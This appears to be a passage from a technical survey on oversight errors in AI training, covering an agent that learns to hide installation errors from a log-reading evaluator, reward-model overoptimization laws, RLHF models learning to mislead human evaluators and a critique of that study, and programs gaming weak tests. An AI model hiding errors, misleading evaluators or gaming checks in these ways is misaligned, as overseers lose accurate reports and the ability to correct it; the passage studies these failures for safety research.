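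Lang and colleagues study the same problem with an AI agent that installs software and can hide its error messages from an evaluator who reads only a log. To see why the agent might learn to hide them, suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5, because hidden errors are harder to fix. Not trying is worth 0. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent never tried. The evaluator therefore scores a hidden failure at −0.5, compared with −4 for a visible one.

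| Agent's method | True average value | Average value according to the evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves errors in the log | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 | 1 |
| Hides errors | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |

Training on the evaluator's ratings teaches the agent to hide its errors. Hiding them benefits the agent unless the evaluator is more than 80% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure.

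Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In Lang and colleagues' other example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. An evaluator who assumes that an empty log means no work teaches the agent to produce a long report that the evaluator doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors "deceptive inflation" and needless reporting "overjustification". They prove that a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't the best must do at least one of these. The proof assumes that each situation always looks the same to the evaluator.

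A training program could try to correct for the overseer's errors by modelling what the overseer believes. In four small tests where standard training failed, this correction led to the best policy three times, once by luck. It can still fail even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the overseer's beliefs. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so the comparisons may not reveal how much the overseer would object to the hiding.

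*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies this analysis to agents whose full record is too long for people to check. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluator overrates it, relative to the better one, by at least the real loss. In the installation example, the loss is 0.5 points and the evaluator overrates hiding by 2.25. The evaluator therefore only needs to reduce the overrating below 0.5 points, which it could perhaps do by checking a sample of installations for hidden errors rather than seeing everything.

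An overseer may also judge accurately during training but make mistakes later, when the system faces harder cases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) compares an honest model with one that predicts what the overseer will accept. If the overseer makes no mistakes during training, both models earn the same reward, and training may produce either one. They behave differently only in later cases where the overseer is wrong.

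### When a learner searches for the errors

A judgement can be accurate for ordinary behaviour and become a poor guide once a learner optimises for it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have been too expensive, they used a large reward model in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a chatbot's answers for the smaller models' scores. As optimisation continued, the large model's score, which they treated as the true one, first rose and then fell.

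The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest learned score. Gao and colleagues found that the true score then follows

R = d(α − βd)

where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n) measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
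| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

They chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the result for 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports another for methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

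More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the gain depends on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a limit K on how far the model may move (measured as d²), the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

Increasing the number of comparisons from ten thousand to a hundred million doubles log M, which raises the possible gain by only about 41%. If developers let the model move much further than log M allows, they risk making it worse. The formula fitted well in tests with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons.

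The large reward model in these experiments is right by definition, so they cover only errors in copying its judgements. More labels reduce those errors, though slowly. A real overseer also makes mistakes of its own, and optimisation can make those more frequent too.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators and two small language models. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to test each one. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

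| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance on the stories. Their labels showed an improvement, so the problem could be found only by checking against the known correct answers.

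However, the experiment had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models never received the story. The language model received a shortened version, which lacked the information needed for the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. It could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it learned to give answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings.

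In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that shortened inputs are common in practice and that real evaluators often lack time to check long texts. Both points are true, but they mean that the story results are evidence about judges with too little information, and weak evidence about ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and note that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in released products.

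### The same analysis for a written rule

For a fixed cost function, J is the verdict of the written rule. If a program applies the rule directly, B and J are identical, and the only copying errors left are sensor faults. The program still misses harm that the rule does not cover, at a rate of P(H, J = safe). Suppose the distance rule detects people behind doors, but in 20 of 1,000 deliveries the robot leaves a hot pan where someone will get burned. The rule's miss rate is then 2%, compared with a bound of 1.5% for the overseer and the Blocker. An engineer needs a record of burns and blows to make this comparison, and the rule of three applies in both cases.

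An overseer's blind spots are not written down anywhere, whereas a reader can spot what the rule leaves out. The overseer's standard may also drift, while the rule's miss rate changes only when the robot or the kitchen does. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that labels shift systematically with a rater's state during a session, which would make an old estimate of the overseer's miss rate unreliable. Engineers who correct the rule can also apply the new version to all the old recordings, if those contain the measurements it needs.

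But a written rule is just as open to gaming. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It never finished the course because it could score more by crashing round in circles. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the training signal was a written rule that a program had to pass the two simplest tests for each problem. The model learned to write wrong programs that passed, and these often also passed the three to five tests that evaluators wrote themselves. The code was harder to read, too, so evaluators relied more on their tests. (Chandna and colleagues point out that a strict length limit may have encouraged the dense code.)

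When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on the known correct answers and the complete sets of tests, correctness improved and the models' mistakes misled people far less often. For programs, this meant replacing one written rule with a more complete one. Human judgement can also be the better signal. OpenAI found in its 2017 experiments that human feedback sometimes worked better than a game's own reward, because people shaped the reward better than the game's designers had.
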